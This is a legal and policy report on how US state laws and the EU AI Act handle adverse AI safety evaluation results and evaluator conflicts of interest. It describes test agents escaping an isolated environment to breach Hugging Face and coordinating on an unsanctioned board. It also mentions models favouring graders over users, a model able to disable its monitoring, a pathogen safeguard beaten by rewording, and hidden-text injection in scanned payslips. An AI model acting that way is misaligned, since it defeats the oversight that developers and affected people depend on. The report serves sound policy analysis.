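# Disclosure duties for adverse AI safety evaluation results and evaluator conflicts of interest

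## What an adverse safety result is and who holds it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards, as do a small number of outside organizations. An adverse result is a test finding that suggests a model has one of these problems. The developer is usually the first to hold it. Governments and deployers (the hospitals, banks and software firms that use the model in their own products and work) learn of it later, in part, or not at all. A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to a specified recipient. Legislators have begun to write such duties for frontier developers, the companies that train models above a legal computing threshold (usually 10^26 operations). People disagree about how much these companies should have to disclose, to whom, and whether they should include what they know about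 the people who ran the test.

### What a test can turn up

Researchers typically evaluate a model by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure what the model can do. If a model breaks into a replica of a company's network without human help, that is an adverse result about capability. Other evaluations look for bad conduct. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites an example from the organization's joint work with OpenAI. As reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for answers that score well) went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what the user had asked for. A result about safeguards is adverse if, for example, a developer trains its model to decline requests for help with a pathogen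 and a tester gets the help by rewording the request.

An adverse result is often weak evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to be sure results mean much outside the test setting. A result also applies only to one version of one model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found safety problems which the developers then fixed before release. An adverse result can therefore be out of date within a month, and a developer may sincerely think there is nothing left to report.

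### Audits and incidents

Here, an evaluation examines a model, while an audit checks whether a company followed the law, a standard, or its own frontier AI framework (its written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk). A company can therefore pass an audit despite an adverse evaluation result. If a developer promised to run a biology test, ran it, got an alarming result and took that result to the committee its framework prescribes, it has complied, and an auditor should say so. If it skipped the test, it would fail the audit but have no adverse result.

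Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, separates third-party risk assessment from compliance auditing. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. A different subsection requires them to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Everyday usage is looser, and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes evaluators as people who audit systems for the companies that create them. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly than the law does, to mean a process in which outsiders with deep access both verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems.

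An adverse result is a finding from a test, while an incident is an event in the world. *California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes this distinction. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the transparency reports that developers publish under the act separately from its mechanism for reporting "critical safety incidents", which the act defines. A result can become an incident, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability, but most adverse results never do. A duty that begins with an incident may therefore cover the break-in but miss the earlier test that showed a break-in was possible.

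### Who runs the tests

Developers do most evaluation themselves. Their in-house teams have the best access but the least independence. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on these teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Government institutes, such as those in Britain and the United States, test some models before release. Several of the best-known outside evaluators are non-profits, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Transluce, and SecureBio, which specializes in biological risk. Consultancies have also started to enter the field, first among them Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Academics and civil society groups do some evaluations too. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide.

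*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) classes the developer as the first party, its contractors as second parties, and evaluators with no commercial or contractual ties to it as third parties. By that standard, many "third-party" evaluators are only partly third parties. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI for its current work there but has signed an agreement that limits what it can publish. Goodfire, a research lab that studies the internal workings of models, will publish findings from its own work at OpenAI, but its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

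Outsiders depend on developers because the most capable models generally run on the developers' own machines. Brundage and colleagues found, in their survey of practice up to December 2025, that most evaluators get only the access any paying user gets. Only the developer can grant more. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. For a model such as Meta's Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download, *The California Report* identifies the obstacle as permission rather than access.

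This dependence could well affect what evaluators report, though the evidence is thin. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, gave Jefferson Public Radio a second-hand account that evaluators admit to being careful because they hope developers will have them back. There is more direct evidence from METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face breach. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they edited their report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and acknowledged that their judgment calls reflected a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They also stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed.

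In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some safety-relevant material would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to outsiders and has them publish reasoned conclusions. The terms vary a good deal. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic's three tiers and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For Apollo Research, it draws on Apollo's own announcement and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

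| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Its findings without approval, minus redactions that it can challenge in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Much the same as the second tier |
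| OpenAI and Transluce, six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations; OpenAI decides on further requests | Its own report, minus redactions and anything about internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, four months | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits; OpenAI can withhold material on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property | Public reports that can explain the limits on its work |

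Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of that pledge. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### The path of a result, and where it stops

An adverse result may never be found if outside testers get too little time with a model or get access too late. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to the evaluators' own voluntary standard, AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit, as NPR reported from the organization's disclosure. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before launch, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary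 for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is still using the model internally.

If the test finds something, the developer decides what to make of it. Under OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), staff put the findings into a Capabilities Report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which may bring in outside experts. OpenAI committed to working with third parties on a closer test only if it judged that a deployment warranted one, and only "when available and feasible". For that reason, the framework scored 25% on outside replication in the assessment. After the internal review, the company can add safeguards and test again, postpone the release, or go ahead. An adverse result can go no further than the advisory group, without anyone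 acting in bad faith, if the group considers the problem minor or solved.

When an outside evaluator also holds the result, its contract with the developer can limit what it publishes. Reuters saw one contract that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. OpenAI denied that it wanted approval rights over whole reports, and Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. Redaction is a harder problem, because what a company regards as a trade secret can also be what a reader needs to judge the risk. If the evaluator can announce that a redaction affected its conclusions, readers know that something is missing, but not whether the redacted material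 was a trade secret or an unfavorable finding.

Some results are reported only inside the company. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public version will omit every result about internal-only models. Other results are published late. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provide for "responsible disclosure periods". Delay clearly makes sense when publication would teach people how to get around a safeguard, but deployers may be running the flawed version in the meantime.

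The usual public outlet for safety results is the system card, a report that developers often publish with a new model. The developer writes it and chooses what to include. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms or leave out their names, and often omit the evaluation method. Outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a developer has softened or withheld a negative finding. Because the card accompanies a release, there is no card for reporting results about a model that the company keeps for internal use.

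A regulator may receive more information than the public does, but the result may also go no further than the regulator. The California Legislature exempted three kinds of report from the state's public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, reports that assess catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, and reports that covered employees make under the state's Labor Code. State officials can share these reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, after weighing trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not include deployers, so a hospital that builds on the model has only the system card, any report that an evaluator has managed to publish, and whatever information its contract with the developer provides. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes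 a channel for passing known vulnerabilities to the many parties they affect as "sorely needed".

### Three questions that need separate answers

Debates about adverse results tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the holder of an adverse result must disclose it. The second is whether the holder must also disclose what it knows about the evaluation, such as an evaluator's conflict of interest (a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias the findings) or a weakness in the method. The third is whether, and for what purposes, the recipient may treat the result as reliable. Disclosure duties cover the first two questions. The third needs a reliability rule, which governs how a recipient may use a result.

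An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A developer gives a two-person evaluator access to its new model for four days. In 6 of 50 attempts, rewording a request gets the model to give detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Nobody with laboratory training has checked whether the help would work, and one of the evaluator's two members owns shares in a rival developer. A hospital chain is about to use the same model to draft letters to patients.

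A government agency with its own testers can rerun the 50 attempts in an afternoon. A shaky result would do the agency little harm, and not receiving it might do a great deal, so there is a decent argument for requiring the developer to send it. If the developer knows about the shares and the missing laboratory check, the agency would want those facts too, but a law that covered only the result would leave the agency to discover them for itself. This evidence would be enough to justify rerunning the test, but not fining the developer.

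The hospital chain is in a different position because it cannot repeat the test, its letters have nothing to do with pathogens, and "6 in 50" without caveats might lead it to drop a model that suits its purpose. Someone could reasonably want to tell the agency but not the hospital, or to tell the hospital only with the caveats attached. If the evaluators had instead had a month, a virologist to confirm the answers, and no shares in any company, they would have had no conflict to disclose and there would be much better grounds for relying on the result. But there was already an argument for telling the agency about the result of the four-day test.

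## What the law makes developers tell governments

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require frontier developers to report to a government about catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws requires a developer to notify anyone just because a test produces an adverse result, though the result may still reach officials later in a summary the developer writes. A developer that wants to sell its model in the EU must tell the regulator there much more.

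The state laws share most of their wording. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's legislators had passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but they made a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul to rewrite it largely on California's model, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records, and WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported the governor's signature on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced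 models operate in all three states.

The table sets out the main terms. The state entries follow the California Legislature's text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU entries rely mainly on METR's comparison of the four regimes, and on Article 101 of the AI Act for the fines.

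| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
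| What triggers an incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief, that one has occurred | Facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred | A serious incident, such as a death or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | European AI Office and national authorities |
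| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

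All three states require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but their penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that failed to report would break the law without risking a fine under it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties.

In the EU, the AI Act imposes the duties and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, and must satisfy the European Commission by other adequate means.

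### Published summaries of risk assessments

Under all three state laws, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its own framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer may therefore have to disclose an adverse result even if it has harmed nobody. It can disclose the result in its system card, in which case the government learns of it when the public does.

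Only results about catastrophic risk count. The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere. A hospital might want to know that a model often gives individual patients dangerous medical advice, but that finding would normally fall outside the definition.

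In the earlier invented example, a developer's model gave detailed help with a dangerous pathogen in 6 of 50 attempts. If the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million and the four-day test was part of the assessment that its framework calls for, it must summarize the result when it releases the model. The statutes set no minimum level of detail. A line such as "outside testers found occasional safeguard failures, which we have addressed" might well be enough, although it doesn't reveal that the failures concerned pathogens or how often they happened. The developer would have to mention the outside evaluator's involvement, but not that one of the evaluator's two members owned shares in a rival, or that nobody with laboratory training had checked the answers. The state laws require disclosure of conflicts of interest only for the compliance auditors that Illinois will require from 2028.

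The developer has a lot of say over whether the duty applies. It writes the framework, so it decides which tests count as assessments and how it will determine that a model has changed enough to need a new report. If a researcher discovers a serious weakness a month after release, the transparency clause does not make the developer publish the finding until it deploys a new or substantially modified version. The developer can be fined for departing from its framework, so a specific promise to test or publish is binding, but the risk of a fine also gives it a reason to keep its promises vague. METR notes that New York will require more detailed frameworks than California does, which may help.

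Illinois will require the summaries in a machine-readable format so that outsiders can check developers' claims more easily. The transparency duty has no start date of its own, so it begins when the act takes effect in January 2027. However, the summaries cover assessments carried out under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028. This gap may not matter much, because California already requires the same companies to have such a framework.

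### Confidential summaries on internal use

The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, which the three laws define as making it available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. For models that only the developer's own staff use, the states require a large frontier developer to send them a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. California lets the developer specify a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the office that receives the summaries must agree to the change.

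These summaries could alert the government to an adverse result about an unreleased model before anyone has been hurt. An incident report could do so only if the model had deceived its developer. Suppose a developer uses a model to write the company's own code and finds that the model can switch off the software that monitors it. If the developer assesses the resulting catastrophic risk, it must send the state a summary of the assessment. The pathogen result is less clearly covered, because that danger comes mainly from what outsiders might do with the model after release.

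The word "any" weakens the duty, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize. A developer's framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, and the developer must follow it, but the developer chooses how often and how thoroughly to do the assessments. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a *Lawfare* article on the Hugging Face breach, warns that a company has an incentive to skip its risk assessments or make them less rigorous if these trigger the duty to report and the law sets no minimum for them. As with the published reports, the statutes require only a summary, and the developer decides what to include.

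The summaries may also stay with the agency that receives them. California must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and its clause on sharing reports with other officials covers incident reports and employees' reports but not internal-use summaries. The Illinois clause covers only incident reports. New York's office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions confusing because a surprising result about an unreleased model is the kind of information federal officials would need for national security, and state agencies often lack the expertise to act on it.

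### Reports of critical safety incidents

The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
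4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens within an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

The first three require actual harm, so no test result can qualify unless the test itself hurts someone. The fourth does not require harm, but it excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it, which are the most obvious source of evidence. If a model deceives its developer in such a test, the developer has no incident to report, however alarming the result. The exclusion has a decent rationale, because evaluators provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and without the exclusion a developer that tested for deception more often would have to file more incident reports. The event could qualify if the same model deceived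 its developer during ordinary work or during a test of something else.

The states differ more on deadlines than on the definition of an incident. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for an internal investigation to remove all doubt. Route Fifty reports that New York's legislators won this change from Hochul, whose own proposal had California's deadline and applied only to confirmed incidents. Neither deadline applies to a well-founded belief that a model could cause a catastrophe next year, because both concern incidents that have already happened.

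All three states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This rule does not fill the gap for adverse results either, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

The reports can be very short. California's reporting mechanism has four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. The developer first judges whether an event qualifies, so the state may never hear about events the developer decides to leave out.

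In the EU, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. METR lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the report must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, and signatories must also look for incidents in outside sources such as media reports and research papers.

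The European reports can reveal some harmless results. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report must include any patterns from monitoring after release that could reasonably be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. It must also describe how safeguards failed or how someone got around them. However, a near miss does not need a report of its own, so governments receive this information only after a serious incident has happened.

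### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

The breach of July 2026 is a useful test of the state definition because it was very alarming but hurt no one. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model in an isolated environment without internet access, with the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity switched off. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then broke into Hugging Face.

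Arnold and Llerena write that OpenAI arguably did not have to report any of this. The first kind of incident requires death or injury from unauthorized access to model weights, and nobody died or was injured. The second requires a catastrophic risk to have materialized, with harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The third also requires death or bodily injury, though it might seem the best match because OpenAI plainly did not intend its agents to leave the test environment. The remaining kind is deception, which they break into three parts.

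It is unclear whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls. They got around restrictions and tried to complete their developer's test with stolen information, but they may have just used every available means to solve the task. In July, the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, after investigating the breach, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. This makes it easier to argue that they subverted a control, but it does not establish whether they deceived anyone.

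The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply. The breach happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking on a specific task in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena see no sign that it was meant to elicit an attack on a real company, so they consider this part arguably met.

They regard the last part, materially increased catastrophic risk, as the hardest to satisfy, because most improvements in capability increase the potential consequences of what a model does, and an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less serious than mass casualties. This seems a little hasty, since catastrophic risk under the statute is a risk of future harm, and the small damage in July does not rule it out. The agents also did two of the three things the statute lists: they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their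 developer's control. A company could reasonably conclude that it had learned something important from the breach about the likelihood of a worse one, or that it had not. Arnold and Llerena are right that a developer often can't know whether an event involved deception or greater risk until someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to help with that investigation.

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. The stricter trigger in New York and Illinois would have helped with uncertainty about the facts, such as whether the agents hid their work, but not with uncertainty about what "deceptive" or "materially" means. If OpenAI did have to file a report, a few sentences would have been enough, so the state might not have learned how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether it had seen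 similar behaviour before. California might learn more from the next quarterly summary on internal use, if OpenAI assessed the breach as a catastrophic risk.

The European wording looks like a better fit because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents and doesn't require anyone to be injured. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they go on the market. That could exclude the unreleased model, though perhaps not GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Office also could not enforce these duties until 2 August, about two weeks after the breach became public.

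Arnold and Llerena offer a legal opinion from outside government. They cite no ruling by a California official and no legal position taken by OpenAI, which they say described the event voluntarily. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public may struggle to find out what California officials or OpenAI concluded. The first annual report on the incidents the office has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027 and must be anonymized and aggregated.

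### The EU model report

The EU requires the fullest account of adverse results. Before a signatory of the Code puts a model with systemic risk on the European market, it must send the AI Office a safety and security model report. According to METR, the report must describe the model's architecture and capabilities, show how the developer identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, describe any involvement of independent outside evaluators, and justify the conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. As in the state laws, the systemic risks include biological and other weapons, loss of control and offensive hacking. They also include harmful manipulation, which the state laws don't cover.

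The invented pathogen result would almost certainly belong in such a report. Under the Code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must identify each systemic risk, analyse it, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A developer that had fixed the weakness could present the risk as acceptable, but it would still have to document the analysis behind that conclusion. It would also be hard to explain a new safeguard without mentioning the failure that prompted it. The Code requires more detail for more serious risks, but the developer has some discretion because it makes the first judgement of how serious a risk is.

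These laws give state officials no special power to demand more information about a system card, but the AI Office has that power. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the enforcement actions available to the Commission from August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. If the AI Office read that an outside team had broken a safeguard in 6 of 50 attempts, it could ask for the transcripts or try the attack itself.

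The office may not, however, have enough people to do so. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter said in 2025 that the Commission should expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and recruit technical experts faster. They had assumed the duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. An adverse result in one of several hundred reports might get little attention.

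The public sees less of this than the AI Office does. A signatory has to publish a summary of its report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may redact the summary. The states make large developers publish their summaries in every case, but don't give their own officials a fuller version.

### False statements and redactions

All three state laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt from the ban.

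The ban applies to what a developer says, so it is most useful against a developer that discusses a risk while holding an adverse result about it, and of limited use against one that stays silent. If the developer in the pathogen case announced that outside testing had found no meaningful help with biological weapons, it would likely violate the ban. If it had no duty to publish the result and said nothing about biological risk, there would be no statement for the Attorney General to challenge. A system card that described four reassuring biology tests but left out the fifth could be misleading even if every sentence in it were true. For a large developer, the omission might also breach the duty to summarize its results.

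When developers publish the required documents, they may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For the pathogen result, it would clearly be right to remove the wording that defeated the safeguard. Removing the success rate would be harder to justify, because it would help a reader judge the risk without teaching anyone how to repeat the attack. Developers can make these decisions without an official's prior approval, but because they must keep the unredacted text, the evidence should still exist if the Attorney General later brings a case.

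### Employees who know about a withheld result

If a developer doesn't disclose an adverse result, officials are most likely to hear of it from someone who works there. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many of the people who run dangerous-capability tests. A developer must not retaliate against these employees for certain disclosures, or use a contract to prevent those disclosures. In California, the employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. California's list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, but Illinois added its own emergency agency to its list.

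The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the frontier AI law. The second ground may not apply when a developer withholds a result, because it may have had no duty to disclose that result. The employee would then have to rely on the first, and a "specific and substantial danger" is hard to support with 6 successes in 50 attempts that no virologist has checked. An employee with a serious but uncertain result is therefore in a weaker position than one with proof that the company lied.

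California makes it easier for an employee to win a retaliation case. Once the employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can also make the developer pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers in both states must run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. They must also share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses. An adverse result that a product team had ignored could reach the board this way.

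Illinois goes further in one respect by amending its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosure of violations of SB 315. METR points out that the new clause does not specify who may receive disclosures, so it may protect someone who goes to the press. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own. In the EU, the Whistleblowing Directive protects employees whose contracts come under EU law, and people can contact the AI Office through an online tool.

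The state protections cover only employees, so none of them helps an outside evaluator. An evaluator whose contract forbids it to publish cannot use them to override the contract. It could use the form for reporting critical safety incidents, which the states must open to the public, but officials are required to review only the reports from developers and may choose whether to review the rest.

### How the reporting duties could change

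There has been little time to enforce these laws. As of early October 2026, California's law is nine months old, the EU's enforcement powers are two months old, and the laws in New York and Illinois have not taken effect. Incident reporting could also change if the federal government sets its own rule. All three states would let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if state officials find it at least as strict, though New York would still require copies of the federal reports.

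New York has the most room to extend its reporting duties without another vote. The New York State Senate's text allows the new office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help with safety and transparency, including but not limited to more information after a critical safety incident. The office could perhaps use this power to require large developers to report certain adverse results, though a developer might object that the legislature chose to require only incident reports. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

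## What developers must tell the businesses that deploy their models

Suppose a bank that lends in Ireland and Colorado buys a tool for assessing loan applications. A software firm built the tool on a frontier developer's model. The tool reads applicants' payslips and recommends whether to lend, and a loan officer usually follows the recommendation. The developer trained the model to ignore instructions hidden in documents. Three months after the sale, the developer's testers find that this safeguard works for typed text but fails in 12 of 40 attempts with scanned images. An applicant could add faint text to a scanned payslip telling the model to treat the income as verified.

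A regulator that heard about this could question the developer, but it doesn't make the bank's lending decisions. The bank can stop accepting scans, check incomes with employers, or decide that it can tolerate the risk on small loans. The developer can't make those choices, and may not know that anyone uses its model to read payslips. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that suppliers know about updates and emerging risks in their own products, while the businesses that build on them know the setting and how the parts interact. Judging how much a failed safeguard matters requires both kinds of knowledge.

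The bank may also have to answer for the harm. Colorado's new law on automated decisions prevents developers and deployers from shifting responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). In the EU, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a bank that uses a high-risk AI system for credit ratings will have to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, and update the assessment when circumstances change. The bank can't account for a flaw in that assessment if nobody has told it about the flaw.

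### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes downstream providers, which build a model into an AI system, from deployers, which use the finished system. The software firm is a downstream provider and the bank is a deployer. The developer owes most of its duties to the software firm, which in turn owes duties to the bank, so news of the failed safeguard may have to pass through two companies.

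The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the developer's main duty, which already applies. Developers of general-purpose models must provide and keep up to date documentation that enables downstream providers to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to comply with the Act. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The duty does not override trade secrets.

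The same article requires developers to prepare a fuller set of documents about the model, including "the results of its evaluation", and give it to regulators on request. The legislators left those words out of the duty to downstream providers. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum that these businesses must receive, such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence, accepted formats and information about its training data. A developer could supply everything on the list without disclosing any test results.

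The software firm could still argue that the safeguard's failure on scanned documents is a limitation, and that the firm cannot understand the model well without knowing about it. That seems the better reading, but it leaves the developer to decide how much detail a "good understanding" needs. The developer also only has to make the documentation available, so it may have complied if it revised a page on its website, even if the software firm did not look.

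From December 2027, the Act will be more explicit about failures. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, a business that adapts an existing AI system for a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then tell that business about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it targeted access for testing. These duties would help the software firm if it had adapted the developer's general-purpose chatbot for lending. But the original provider can avoid them by clearly specifying that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do that.

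If the software firm had instead built its own system on the bare model, a different paragraph of Article 25 would require the firm and the developer to have a written agreement specifying the information and help the firm needs to comply with the Act. High-risk systems must be robust and secure, so Schnurr writes that suppliers may need to share information about possible vulnerabilities. He would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider of the high-risk system concerning that system. Each supplier would get information from its own suppliers in turn. Microsoft, which sells access to AI models, was among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appears, though according to the paper they bear no responsibility for its contents. The limit is still hard to dispute on practical grounds, because a business can't sign an agreement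 with a supplier it doesn't know about.

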